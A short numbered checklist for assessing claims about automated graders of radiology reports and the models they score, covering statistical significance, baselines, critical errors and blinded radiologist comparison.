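1. Decide whether the claim is about graders or about the models they score. A better grader doesn't make any model more factual.
2. Look for a confidence interval on the difference itself, calculated from the same cases and resampled by study.
3. Find out how many cases separated the two systems. If there were only a dozen, the result is weak however large the test set was.
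4. Check whether the order stays the same with each reader and when the researchers run the grader again.
5. In a model comparison, check whether people labeled some of each model's reports, so that the grader's errors on each are known.
6. Compare the gain with what a trivial program achieves, such as one that counts findings.
7. Look at critical errors on their own.
8. Find out how many graders, settings or measures the researchers tried, and whether the gain held up on data they had not used to choose among them.
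9. Look for evidence that radiologists, comparing the reports without knowing their source, also prefer the higher-scoring ones.
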